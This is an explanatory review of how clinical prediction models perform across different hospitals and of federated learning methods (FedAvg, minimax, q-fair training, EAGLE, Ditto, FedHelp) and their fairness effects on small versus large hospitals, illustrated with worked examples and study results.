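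The model's sensitivity in Ho Chi Minh City is a misleading measure of its accuracy there. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, it flagged 91% of the COVID-19 patients, a higher share than at any of the British hospitals. But it also flagged 86% of the patients without COVID-19, so it cleared only about 64 of those 460 patients.

Yang and colleagues then tried to repair the model in several ways.

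| Model | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| British model with the missing features filled in | 0.590 | 0.522 |
| Local model | 0.664 | 0.662 |
| British model, further trained on local patients | 0.707 | 0.650 |

Filling in the missing features with plausible values generated from similar British patients made almost no difference. Training on local patients helped much more. In Ho Chi Minh City, the best approach was to start from the British model and continue training it on Vietnamese patients. In Hanoi, that was no better than a model trained only on local patients.

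None of these models reached the 0.76 to 0.82 that the British hospitals had with the same features. Poorer records may be part of the reason. The lowest haemoglobin value in the Vietnamese data was 11 grams per litre, which is barely possible, so staff may have entered a result in the wrong unit.

Differences between the patients probably matter more than poorer records. The Vietnamese data came from intensive care units that took the most severe cases, and two thirds to three quarters of the patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% in Britain. Patients without COVID-19 often had another serious infection. As Yang and colleagues point out, it is harder to tell COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg. The study therefore shows that a model can fail badly when it is used in a poorer country, but not how much of the failure comes from the records.

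### Sepsis models at large and small American hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic, an American company that sells electronic record systems, supplies hundreds of hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Researchers have therefore been able to test it at very different hospitals, and it has generally ranked patients by risk more accurately at the less specialised ones.

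In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), Lyons and colleagues tested the first version of the sepsis model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient visits. According to a summary on the University of Michigan's website, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

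Epic's second version, which each hospital system adjusts to its own patients, shows a similar pattern. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 at two tertiary centres and 0.90 in a group of academic and community hospitals. The highest AUC, 0.92, was at a safety-net hospital, one that treats many patients who can't pay. A rival model from Duke University also performed well at other hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the emergency departments of a community health system and found an AUC above 0.9 at all four sites.

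In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in one Massachusetts-based system. The AUC was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two critical access hospitals, which are small and remote.

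Doctors at the critical access hospitals would still have found the alerts less useful, because sepsis was rarer there (0.9% of visits, compared with 3.9% at the academic centres). Across the whole system, one threshold flagged 82% of visits with sepsis and 19% of visits without it. If those rates held everywhere, about one flagged patient in seven would have sepsis at an academic centre, compared with one in 27 at a critical access hospital. A critical access hospital with few nurses would therefore need much more of their time to find each case.

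A high AUC at a small hospital can also reflect an easier task. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.92 among patients who went home from the emergency department, but only 0.75 among those doctors admitted. Patients are easier to rank when most are clearly not very ill. A hospital that sends its serious cases elsewhere could have a high AUC and still do badly with the few difficult patients it keeps.

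Labels affect the comparison too. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used. This range is wider than the difference between hospital types. Some definitions count a patient only if doctors took a culture (a test that grows bacteria from blood or another sample) and gave antibiotics. A hospital that takes fewer cultures will therefore record less sepsis. If the model also misses the unrecorded cases, they won't lower its measured sensitivity.

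Studies can also exclude patients with missing data. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. They made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the hospital system. The highest share was at the University of Michigan, a large tertiary centre, so slow blood counts aren't only a problem at poor hospitals. The researchers set the threshold there to flag 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients without a model, since these patients were already ill when they arrived.

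The small hospitals in these studies had advantages that most small hospitals lack. The two critical access hospitals belong to Mass General Brigham, a large system with two major academic centres, and use the same electronic records as the rest of the system. Their model was trained on about 250,000 visits from across the system. Their results show how well a model can rank patients at a small hospital with a strong partner. An independent 25-bed hospital would have neither the software nor enough cases to train such a model itself.

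## Why does training a model together help some hospitals more than others?

A 25-bed hospital with too few cases to train a model alone can train one with other hospitals. Its benefit depends on how many cases it has and how closely its patients resemble those elsewhere. In the usual form of federated learning, a hospital with nine times as many cases has nine times as much influence on the shared model, so a small hospital gets a model that mostly fits other hospitals' patients. That model can be far better than anything the small hospital could train alone if those patients are like its own, but it can be worse if they aren't. Researchers have proposed several ways to make the benefits more even, but some of them narrow the gap mainly by making the model worse for large hospitals.

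### Federated averaging

In each round of the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), a server sends out the current parameters, each hospital trains the model further on its own patients, and the server averages the parameters the hospitals return. Each hospital's weight in this average is its share of the cases (Poulain, Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2023, *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records*).

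Suppose a teaching hospital with 900 cases returns the value 2 for one parameter, and a district hospital with 100 cases returns 4. The new shared value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2.

The aim is to find the parameters w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w)

Here nₖ is the number of cases at hospital k, n is the total, and Fₖ(w) is the loss at hospital k, which measures how wrong the model is, on average, about that hospital's patients. These weights count every patient equally, as training on pooled records would. That is reasonable, but it means that an improvement at the teaching hospital counts nine times as much as the same improvement at the district hospital.

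Large hospitals can have even more influence than their weights alone give them. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that hospitals usually train on a fixed number of cases at a time. A hospital with nine times the cases therefore adjusts the model nine times as often in each round, which moves its copy further towards its own patients before the server gives that copy the larger weight.

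The method of combining models matters most when one member of the network is much larger than the rest. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, compared FedAvg with six other methods for combining models that predict deaths in hospital. Across 49 American hospitals, none with more than 5.5% of the cases, the seven methods' AUCs were within 0.009 of each other. The researchers then treated 12 care units of one Boston hospital as separate hospitals. The emergency department had 79% of the cases, and the AUCs differed by up to 0.019. FedAvg peaked after about seven of the 50 training rounds and then declined. SCAFFOLD, which corrects for the pull of each site's own data on the model, did better and kept improving for most of the training. A network of one teaching hospital and a few district hospitals would be more like the care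 units than the 49 hospitals.

The comparison also left out most small hospitals. To have enough data for training and testing, Tertulino and colleagues included only hospitals with at least 100 deaths, which excluded 158 of the 207. The excluded hospitals had about 400 patient stays each.

Lee, Gong and colleagues, in *Revisit the Stability of Vanilla Federated Learning Under Diverse Conditions*, also found little difference in accuracy between FedAvg and seven more complex methods for recognising blood cells and skin lesions, and they recommend FedAvg for hospitals with few resources. Those results are for the whole network, but Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity-based Federated Learning for Resolving Disparities in Medical Diagnosis*, looked at six sites with skin images separately. Compared with training alone, FedAvg mainly helped the sites with 655 and 351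 training images. It did not help the largest site, with 9,930 images, or the smallest, which had 180 and therefore only about 1% of the weight in the shared model. The pattern was different in the four-hospital simulation in *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), where the smaller hospitals gained more than the largest.

### Two hospitals estimating one average

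An example shows why the results vary. Suppose two hospitals each want to know the average haemoglobin level of their own patients with a certain disease. The small hospital has 100 cases and the large one has 900. Within each hospital, levels have a standard deviation of 10 grams per litre, and the true averages at the two hospitals differ by D.

The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value. For a hospital working alone, this error is the squared standard deviation divided by the number of cases. That gives 100/100 = 1 for the small hospital and 100/900 = 0.111 for the large one.

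If they combine their averages as FedAvg would, they use 1,000 cases, and the error due to chance falls to 0.1 for both. But the joint estimate now aims at a point between the two true averages, 0.9 D away from the small hospital's and 0.1 D away from the large one's. The squared errors are therefore:

small hospital: 0.81 D² + 0.1

large hospital: 0.01 D² + 0.1

| True difference D | Small hospital alone | Small hospital jointly | Large hospital alone | Large hospital jointly |
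|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.34 | 0.111 | 0.140 |

Training a model together can help or hurt the small hospital more than the large one. When the hospitals' patients are alike, the small hospital's error falls by 90% and the large one's by 10%. When the true averages differ by 2, the small hospital's error more than triples, while the large one's rises by about a quarter.

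Both hospitals stop gaining when D reaches about 1.05. They cannot easily tell which side of that point they are on, because the difference between their measured averages typically has a chance error of the same size. If they measure a difference of 1, the true difference could easily be 0, or it could be 2. Even a difference of 2 is only a fifth of the variation between individual patients. A real model has thousands of parameters or more, so a hospital may gain on some and lose on others. Large differences are plausible in practice, since the British COVID-19 model did little better than chance in Hanoi.

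Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, analyse the general case, with any number of hospitals whose true values vary at random. In one of their examples, a hospital with 6 cases has an error of 1.67 alone. Its error falls to 1.57 if it joins a hospital with 20 cases, but rises to 1.73 if it joins one with 40. The larger partner's extra cases reduce the error due to chance, but they also pull the joint estimate further from the small hospital's true value.

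### Weighting by quality and adding noise

Some networks also weight hospitals by the quality of their data or models, which makes sense if some hospitals' labels are unreliable. *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity* (2026) multiplies each site's number of cases by a quality score during early training, then shifts the weight back towards the number of cases. If the teaching hospital (900 cases) scores 0.9 and the district hospital (100 cases) scores 0.5, the district hospital's share falls from 10% to 5.8%. In the haemoglobin example with D = 1, this would raise the small hospital's error from 0.91 to 0.99, removing nearly all its gain from joining.

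*Personalized and Adaptive Federated Learning for Canine Cardiomegaly Keypoint Prediction* (2026), a study of heart images from dogs, uses a milder formula that combines the number of cases with a factor of 1 + 0.3q. With the same quality scores, the district hospital would keep 9.1% of the weight.

Quality weighting doesn't always favour large hospitals. The method that multiplies N by q is meant for networks where large sites have poor labels, and the evidence that large hospitals label more reliably is weak. Measuring quality is the harder problem. The study of dogs' hearts uses each site's loss on validation cases held back from training. A small hospital has few of these cases, so its score depends heavily on chance. Its model may also have a high loss because its patients are harder to diagnose, even if its records are accurate.

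Some methods go further and discard models that differ too much from the rest. Tertulino and colleagues tested one that averages only the largest group of similar updates, and it had the lowest AUC of the seven methods in the care-unit comparison. A rural hospital with unusual patients could easily fall outside that group.

Privacy protection can also reduce a small hospital's influence. Hospitals sometimes add random noise to their parameters before sharing them, because the parameters can still reveal something about patients. Suppose each hospital in the example wants to hide whether any one patient is in its records, and haemoglobin values can span 60 grams per litre. One patient can shift an average of 100 cases by 0.6 grams per litre, but an average of 900 cases by only 0.067. The small hospital therefore needs noise nine times as large to hide one patient equally well.

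If the noise has a standard deviation of twice that shift, it adds 1.44 to the small hospital's squared error and 0.02 to the large one's. With FedAvg's weights, the joint error rises by only 0.03 because the small hospital's average has little weight. But a network that weights averages by their reliability would respond to the noise by cutting the small hospital's share from 10% to 5%. If both hospitals had equal weight, the noise would add about 0.36 to the joint error, so it also increases the error that comes from giving small hospitals more weight.

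Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, measured how noise affects accuracy, using breast ultrasound images divided among eight simulated hospitals. Each hospital first limits how much any one patient can change the model. If g is the change in the parameters that would best fit a patient and C is the limit, the hospital replaces g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), then adds noise in proportion to C. Without noise, the best model told normal from abnormal scans with 98.5% accuracy. With strong noise, accuracy on this task stayed above 82%, but the best result on the harder diagnostic tasks was 68%.

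The limit C probably also affects some hospitals more than others. Patients influence training most when the model is badly wrong about them, and a hospital unlike the rest of the network will have more such patients. Networks can avoid adding noise by averaging their models on a protected server, so that nobody sees any single hospital's parameters. Makhanov and colleagues mention a network of 12 hospitals in eight countries that does this.

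### Training for the hospital with the worst results

The simplest remedy is to give every hospital the same weight. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) describes how weighting by size can leave smaller hospitals under-represented when hospital sizes differ a lot. In the haemoglobin example, equal weights put the joint estimate halfway between the two hospitals' averages, and both hospitals have an error of 0.25 D² + 0.28.

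Minimax training, also called agnostic federated learning, instead looks for the model whose worst result at any hospital is as good as possible:

minimise over w: maxₖ Fₖ(w)

If the loss is the squared distance from each hospital's own average, the answer in the example is again the halfway point. With D = 1, the small hospital's error falls from 0.91 under FedAvg to 0.53, while the large one's rises from 0.11 to 0.53. The gap closes completely, but the large hospital's error is almost five times what it would have been if it had worked alone. With D = 0, both hospitals are worse off than under FedAvg, because the method loses most of the benefit of the extra 800 cases. This is levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-off hospital gets worse.

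In q-fair training, the network can choose how far to go in this direction. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) introduced the method, which borrows from ways of sharing capacity fairly in wireless networks. It raises each hospital's loss to a power:

minimise over w: Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w)^(q+1) / (q+1)

q-FFL in effect multiplies each hospital's weight by its loss raised to the power q. With q = 0 it is the same as FedAvg, and as q grows it approaches minimax training. If a teaching hospital has nine times the weight of a district hospital under FedAvg, and the loss is 0.3 at the teaching hospital and 0.6 at the district hospital, then q = 1 reduces the ratio to 4.5 and q = 2 reduces it to 2.25.

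Both methods assume that a high loss at a hospital means the model is neglecting it. Erraji and colleagues object that part of the loss may come from noise, which no training can remove. If the best achievable loss is 0.4 at one hospital and 0.2 at another, making the losses equal means a loss of at least 0.4 at both.

The hospital with more noise may well be the large one, since Epic's sepsis models did worse at tertiary centres than at less specialised hospitals. A minimax model trained across such hospitals could mainly benefit the tertiary centres, at the expense of the smaller ones.

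A hospital can also have a high loss because its labels are wrong. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Ditto* that methods which give rare or struggling members more weight can easily fit the model to corrupted data. A district hospital that often recorded the wrong diagnosis could therefore gain influence over the model because of those errors.

Annapareddy, Preston and Fox (2023), in *Fairness and Privacy in Federated Learning and Their Implications in Healthcare*, describe a compromise called bounded group loss, which sets a maximum loss for every group without requiring the losses to be equal, because equalizing them tends to reduce accuracy for everyone. They add that minimax training works best in small networks.

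### Equal gains from joining

Erraji and colleagues propose a different target. They compare the shared model's loss at each hospital with the best loss that hospital could reach alone, written Fₖ*. The difference, rₖ = Fₖ(w) − Fₖ*, is the cost of joining, and it is negative if the hospital gains. Their method, EAGLE, tries to make this cost similar for everyone:

minimise over w: (1/K) Σₖ Fₖ(w) + λ · variance of the rₖ

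K is the number of hospitals, and λ sets how strongly the network enforces equal costs. This avoids penalising a hospital for having easy patients. EAGLE shares the gains fairly, but it isn't designed to narrow the gap. If joining lowers every hospital's loss by the same amount, the differences in loss between hospitals don't change.

EAGLE can also narrow the gap between clients by making the better-performing ones worse. Erraji and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits divided among five simulated clients, some of which had mostly ambiguous images.

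| Method | Average accuracy | Cost of joining, worst-off client | Cost of joining, best-off client | Variance of the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.9% | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 |
| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | 89.7% | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 84.3% | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, λ = 3 | 81.8% | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 |

A mild setting helped slightly but didn't reduce the variance. With λ = 3 the costs were almost equal, but every client did worse than it would have by training alone. Minimax training did worse than FedAvg for the worst-off client, with a cost of −0.016. On a second image set, of handwritten characters, q-fair training made almost no difference. The worst-off client's cost was 0.106 with FedAvg, 0.104 with q = 1 and 0.118 with q = 5, and each of these varied between runs by far more than the differences between them.

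EAGLE also requires an estimate of how well each hospital could do alone. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate takes many local cases, which small hospitals lack.

Many studies in this field judge fairness by the spread of results between members. For example, Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, penalise differences between members during training and report more even accuracy, with the average maintained or improved. But stronger hospitals can still lose accuracy when the spread shrinks and the average holds. If accuracy at two hospitals goes from 90% and 60% to 78% and 72%, the average stays at 75%, but the first hospital loses 12 percentage points.

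### A model for each hospital

Levelling down happens because all the hospitals have to use the same model. Personalised methods drop that requirement. In Ditto, the hospitals train a shared model w by FedAvg or another method. Each hospital also trains its own model vₖ, which it keeps:

minimise over vₖ: Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2) · ‖vₖ − w‖²

The second term penalizes moving away from the shared model. With λ = 0, each hospital's model is purely local, and as λ grows, it approaches the shared one. In each round, a hospital updates its copy of the shared model and sends it back as usual. It then adjusts its own model a little towards its own patients and a little towards the shared model. Li and colleagues found that accuracy varied about 10% less between members with Ditto than with the best earlier fairness methods, and average accuracy was similar or better.

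In the haemoglobin example, with a loss of half the squared distance, the personal estimate is (own average + λ × joint average) / (1 + λ), so setting λ = 1 puts it halfway between the two. Donahue and Kleinberg also study the best possible personalised estimate, in which each hospital gives the other's average the weight that minimises its own error. For the small hospital, the best weight on the large one's average is 1 / (1.11 + D²), which is 90% when D = 0, 47% when D = 1 and 20% when D = 2.

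The table compares the mean squared errors of each method.

| Method | Small, D = 0 | Small, D = 1 | Small, D = 2 | Large, D = 0 | Large, D = 1 | Large, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FedAvg | 0.10 | 0.91 | 3.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Minimax or equal weights | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Ditto, λ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
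| Best weights for each hospital | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With D = 1, the small hospital does equally well under minimax training, Ditto and the best personal weights, but only minimax training worsens the large hospital's results. With the best weights, neither hospital does worse than it would alone, since it could ignore the other's data. But the best weights, like the best λ for Ditto, depend on D, which the hospitals can't measure accurately. Setting λ to 1 works well when D = 1, but when D = 2 it leaves the small hospital worse off than if it had never joined.

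Evidence on personalisation from medical data is mixed. When Tertulino and colleagues let each site train the shared model a little further on its own patients, the AUC rose by 0.010 to 0.024 for six of the seven methods in the care-unit comparison, but by at most 0.002 across the 49 hospitals. Personalisation seems to help most where one member dominates. In the skin-image test, the personalised method PFedBayes beat FedAvg at all six sites, by 4.0 percentage points at the largest and 3.4 at the smallest. There was therefore no levelling down, but the gap stayed about the same.

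### Should errors be equal, or in proportion to cases?

Whether a small hospital's higher error is unfair depends partly on why it has fewer cases. Donahue and Kleinberg distinguish two notions of fairness. If a hospital has few cases because it is poor, a network might aim to make errors similar. This is egalitarian fairness, which limits the ratio between any two hospitals' errors:

errᵢ / errⱼ ≤ λ

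If two hospitals have similar resources but one has put more effort into collecting data, a network might prefer to reward that effort. Under proportional fairness, a hospital with a third of the cases may have up to about three times the error. For a smaller hospital i and a larger hospital j, the condition is:

errᵢ ≤ α · (nⱼ / nᵢ) · errⱼ

The small hospital does better than its number of cases would suggest when α is below 1, and worse when α is above 1.

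Donahue and Kleinberg prove a limit on how unequal hospitals' errors can become, both under FedAvg and with the best personal weights. The limit depends on how much patients vary within a hospital (μ, the squared standard deviation) compared with how much hospitals' true values vary (σ²). If the largest hospital has at most c · μ/σ² cases, no hospital's error can be more than 2c + 1 times another's. In the haemoglobin example, μ is 100. If hospitals' true averages typically differ by 1, σ² is 0.5 and μ/σ² is 200. The large hospital has 900 cases, so c is 4.5 and the limit is 10. The actual ratio under FedAvg is 8.3. If averages typically differ by 2, the limit rises to 37 and the actual ratio to 24. So when hospitals differ a lot, the limit still allows a small hospital's error to be many times a large hospital's.

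Their result on proportional fairness is more encouraging. With the best personal weights, α is never above 1. The same holds for FedAvg as long as every hospital does at least as well as it would alone. In the example, α is 0.92 when D = 1 and 2.65 when D = 2, but in the second case both hospitals would do better on their own.

When hospitals train alone, their errors are inversely proportional to their number of cases, so a hospital with a ninth of the cases has nine times the error. An α of 1 or less means that joining a network doesn't increase this ratio. The large hospital's error doesn't rise either, so the absolute difference can't grow. In this model, then, any network that leaves no member worse off narrows the gap or keeps it from widening. The gap closes completely only if the hospitals' true values are identical, because otherwise the larger hospital always has the lower error.

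The proof covers estimates of averages and simple linear models, and assumes hospitals differ only in their number of cases and their true values. It doesn't cover networks in which some hospitals lack features, where the gap could still widen even though every member gains.

### Helping small hospitals without a shared model of one size

Wang and colleagues propose FedHelp for networks of large hospitals and hospitals in underserved regions. They argue that a small hospital has too few images and the resources for only a small model, while a large hospital can train a large model and has little reason to take part if the others only hold it back.

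Small hospitals get help from large commercial image models outside the network. They query these models once over the internet with public images, so no patient data leave the hospital. Each small hospital then trains its own model both to diagnose its own patients and to match the large models' answers on the public images.

Each large hospital trains a large model and a small one, and shares the small one with the network. The small model learns to reproduce the large model's predicted probabilities. The large model learns only which diagnoses the small one ranks highest (the top three in the skin-image test), so that the small model's less accurate probabilities don't make the large model less accurate. The server averages the small models from all the hospitals, for example with FedAvg, and sends the result back for the next round.

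Wang and colleagues tested FedHelp on skin images with eight possible diagnoses and on chest X-rays for pneumonia. On both tasks it was more accurate than all nine rival methods at each of the six sites. The table shows the largest and smallest sites.

| Task | Site | Training images | FedAvg | FedHelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Largest | 9,930 | 49.7% | 59.2% |
| Skin images | Smallest | 180 | 23.5% | 40.0% |
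| Chest X-rays | Largest | 3,134 | 78.6% | 90.4% |
| Chest X-rays | Smallest | 109 | 64.9% | 76.5% |

In both FedHelp tests, the largest site gained about 10 percentage points or more, so there was no levelling down. Some of that gain may come from using a larger model than the FedAvg sites did, but four of the rival methods also gave large sites the larger model and performed much worse.

The gap narrowed only for the skin images, from 26 points to 19. For the chest X-rays, it was 14 points both before and after, but it grew in relative terms. The smallest site got 1.6 times as many X-rays wrong as the largest before, and 2.5 times as many after.

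The figures for the smallest sites are very uncertain. The smallest skin site had 45 test images, so its 16.5-point improvement reflects only seven or eight images. The smallest X-ray site had 12, so a single image changes its score by more than eight points. Even with FedHelp, the smallest skin site's model was wrong about 60% of the time, far too often for use in diagnosis.

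## Which hospitals gained in the studies that measured it?

Hospitals with few cases usually gained the most from training models with other hospitals, and some gained a great deal. Large hospitals gained little, and in several studies they lost some accuracy. But very few of the "small" hospitals in this research are under-resourced. Most are university hospitals that see few patients with one condition, or artificial slices of a single dataset.

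### Kidney injury after heart surgery

Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, compared several ways of training a model to predict kidney injury in the week after heart surgery. They trained the models on 43,926 operations at 23 American hospitals and tested them on later patients. The data included 426 features for each patient, including blood results, medicines and blood pressure during the operation.

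Their own federated method, called stacking, has four steps:

1. Each hospital trains a model on part of its cases and sends it to a server, which passes all the models on to every hospital.
2. Each hospital runs all the models on another part of its cases, so every patient there gets one set of predictions from each hospital's model.
3. The hospitals send these predictions and the patients' actual outcomes to the server, which trains a second model to combine them.
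4. The server sends the combining model to every hospital. For a new patient, a hospital runs all the first-stage models and lets the second model turn their answers into one estimate.

Stacking needs only this one exchange, whereas FedAvg repeats its exchange for many rounds. But stacking sends individual patients' predictions and outcomes outside the hospital, while their features stay inside.

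| Method | AUC, any kidney injury | AUC, stage 2 or 3 | AUC, stage 3 (most severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local models | 0.770 | 0.796 | 0.821 |
| Federated stacking | 0.826 | 0.861 | 0.887 |
| Average of the hospitals' predictions, weighted by cases | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Pooled model | 0.856 | 0.890 | 0.911 |

A weighted average of the hospitals' predictions did as well as stacking. Cao and colleagues put this down to how similar the hospitals were.

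The local AUC of 0.770 is hard to compare with the others because it excludes hospitals that could not train a model. It also ranks patients from different hospitals together even though different models scored them, which lowers the AUC if one hospital's model tends to give higher scores than another's.

The results for single hospitals avoid both problems and support the same conclusion. The local model did not have the highest AUC at any hospital. Even without pooled data, stacking beat the local model at all but one hospital for the outcome of any kidney injury. The local model beat stacking mostly at the largest hospitals, and by small margins.

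The hospitals with the fewest cases gained the most. Five could not train a local model. Four of these five had an AUC above 0.80 with the pooled model, and three did with stacking.

Cao and colleagues also trained models on randomly chosen groups of one to 23 hospitals, 100 times for each group size. About half of the total gain in AUC came with the first four hospitals, so even a small network can be useful, at least if its members resemble these hospitals.

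Those members were nearly all academic hospitals, which supplied 98.1% of the cases. The hospital-by-hospital comparison uses the later period, when only 21 of 18,132 patients had their operation at a non-academic hospital. A separate test at four outside hospitals included 497 cases from community hospitals, but the four had no local models for comparison. A hospital that performs open-heart surgery also has surgeons, anaesthetists and intensive care. So the study shows that an academic hospital with few heart operations gains from a network, but a district hospital may be in a very different position.

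The researchers also did not check calibration at each hospital. The share of patients with kidney injury ranged from 23.6% to 34.0% across the middle half of hospitals, so a shared model's estimates could be too high at some hospitals and too low at others.

### Four questions for each study

Four questions help in judging claims that joint training benefits small hospitals:

- Did the researchers compare the joint model with each hospital's local model?
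- Did they report results for each hospital, or only for the network?
- Did the hospitals really differ in level, or only in their number of cases?
- Did the gap shrink, or did only the small hospital's error fall?

Cao and colleagues compared local models and looked at each hospital, though the hospitals differed in number of cases and hardly in level. The gap in AUC almost certainly shrank, because the hospitals with the fewest cases had poor local models and gained most, while the largest barely changed.

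### Twenty-one hospitals in Brazil

Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used a more varied set of hospitals. They predicted which patients would die, using records of 17,022 patients from the first months of the pandemic at 21 hospitals in all five regions of Brazil. They compared local and federated versions of three kinds of model on the same test patients at each hospital.

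Federated logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, was no better on average than the local version (an AUC gain of 0.002). A small neural network gained 0.060, and a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, gained 0.053. Wichmann and colleagues used 550 trees in the forest. Each hospital grew a share in proportion to its number of patients, and the server then combined all the trees into one forest.

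The smallest hospital had 86 patients, so it contributed about three trees to the shared random forest. Its AUC rose by 0.368, almost entirely because of other hospitals' trees. Its local model must have been poor, with an AUC of at most about 0.63, since AUC cannot exceed 1. The size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.63, because the researchers kept a fifth of each hospital's patients for testing, or about 17 patients here.

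Clear gains were concentrated at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At most hospitals the confidence interval included zero, so joint training may have made no difference. At the Hospital Estadual de Luziânia, the federated neural network was clearly worse than the local one, by 0.088. At the two largest hospitals, the local versions of logistic regression and the neural network were slightly but significantly better than the federated ones. Both the gains and the losses fit the haemoglobin example.

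Wichmann and colleagues also looked at whether hospitals in poorer regions gained more, and found no consistent link.

| Region | Average patients per hospital | Average AUC gain, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| South | 397 | 0.095 |
| Central-West | 468 | 0.131 |
| Southeast | 1,217 | 0.025 |

The South and the Southeast have the highest incomes of the five regions, yet the South gained almost four times as much as the Southeast. The gains depended on how many patients each hospital had in the study. A well-funded hospital with few COVID-19 patients gains in the same way as a poor one, so a gain "for small hospitals" in such a study is not necessarily a gain for under-resourced ones.

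### Networks in which large hospitals lost

Joint training can also make every member worse off. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) used data on 24,521 patients from five intensive care databases. Its models predicted whether a patient on a ventilator would cope after staff lowered the air pressure it maintains in the lungs.

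| Database | Patients | Local AUC | Federated AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 American hospitals | 3,347 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Boston | 3,494 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Augsburg, Germany | 1,783 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Bern, Switzerland | 10,040 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Amsterdam | 5,857 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The local model beat the federated one everywhere, including in Augsburg, which had the fewest patients. Even pooling all the records didn't help any of the five. The most likely reason is that none of them was short of data. Each patient could contribute many episodes, and Augsburg alone had almost 9,000. The databases also differed a lot. Staff managed to lower the pressure in 18% of episodes in Bern and 46% in Boston.

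The gap between the best and worst databases narrowed from 0.16 to 0.15, but only because the best one lost slightly more than the worst. The researchers also treated the first database as a single member, although 208 hospitals contributed to it, so the results don't show whether any small hospitals among them gained or lost.

The results were more lopsided at a Taiwanese hospital with branches in Taipei, Hsinchu and Yunlin. *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities* reports that federated learning lowered the AUC of the model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 from 0.96 to 0.90 in Taipei, while results improved at the other two branches. The share of patient pairs that the model ranked wrongly in Taipei rose from 4% to 10%, so the gap narrowed partly because Taipei's patients got a worse model. The baseline for the other two branches was Taipei's model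 applied to their patients, so the comparison can't show whether they would have done better with their own local models.

Joint training can widen or narrow the gap between hospitals. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* tested models that measure angles of the lower spine and pelvis on X-rays. For one of these angles, replacing local models with one trained jointly using FedAvg cut the average error at two hospitals with few images from 16.5° to 6.9° and from 11.1° to 5.4°. The error fell less at two hospitals with many images, from 5.9° to 5.1° and from 6.5° to 4.9°. The difference between the best and worst of the four hospitals shrank from 10.6° to 2.0°. Individual errors varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain, but this is the pattern that supporters of joint training hope for.

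### Earlier studies of chest X-rays

Much of the optimism about small hospitals dates from the pandemic. In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 16,148 cases across 20 institutions on five continents in a few months. The model used a chest X-ray, vital signs and blood results to predict how much oxygen a patient would need.

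The shared model's average AUC was above 0.92, 16% better than that of the local models when each site tested on its own patients. If that is a relative increase, the local average was about 0.79. The shared model did better at every site, even those with a lot of data. Flores and colleagues report that sites with small datasets could hardly train a useful model on their own.

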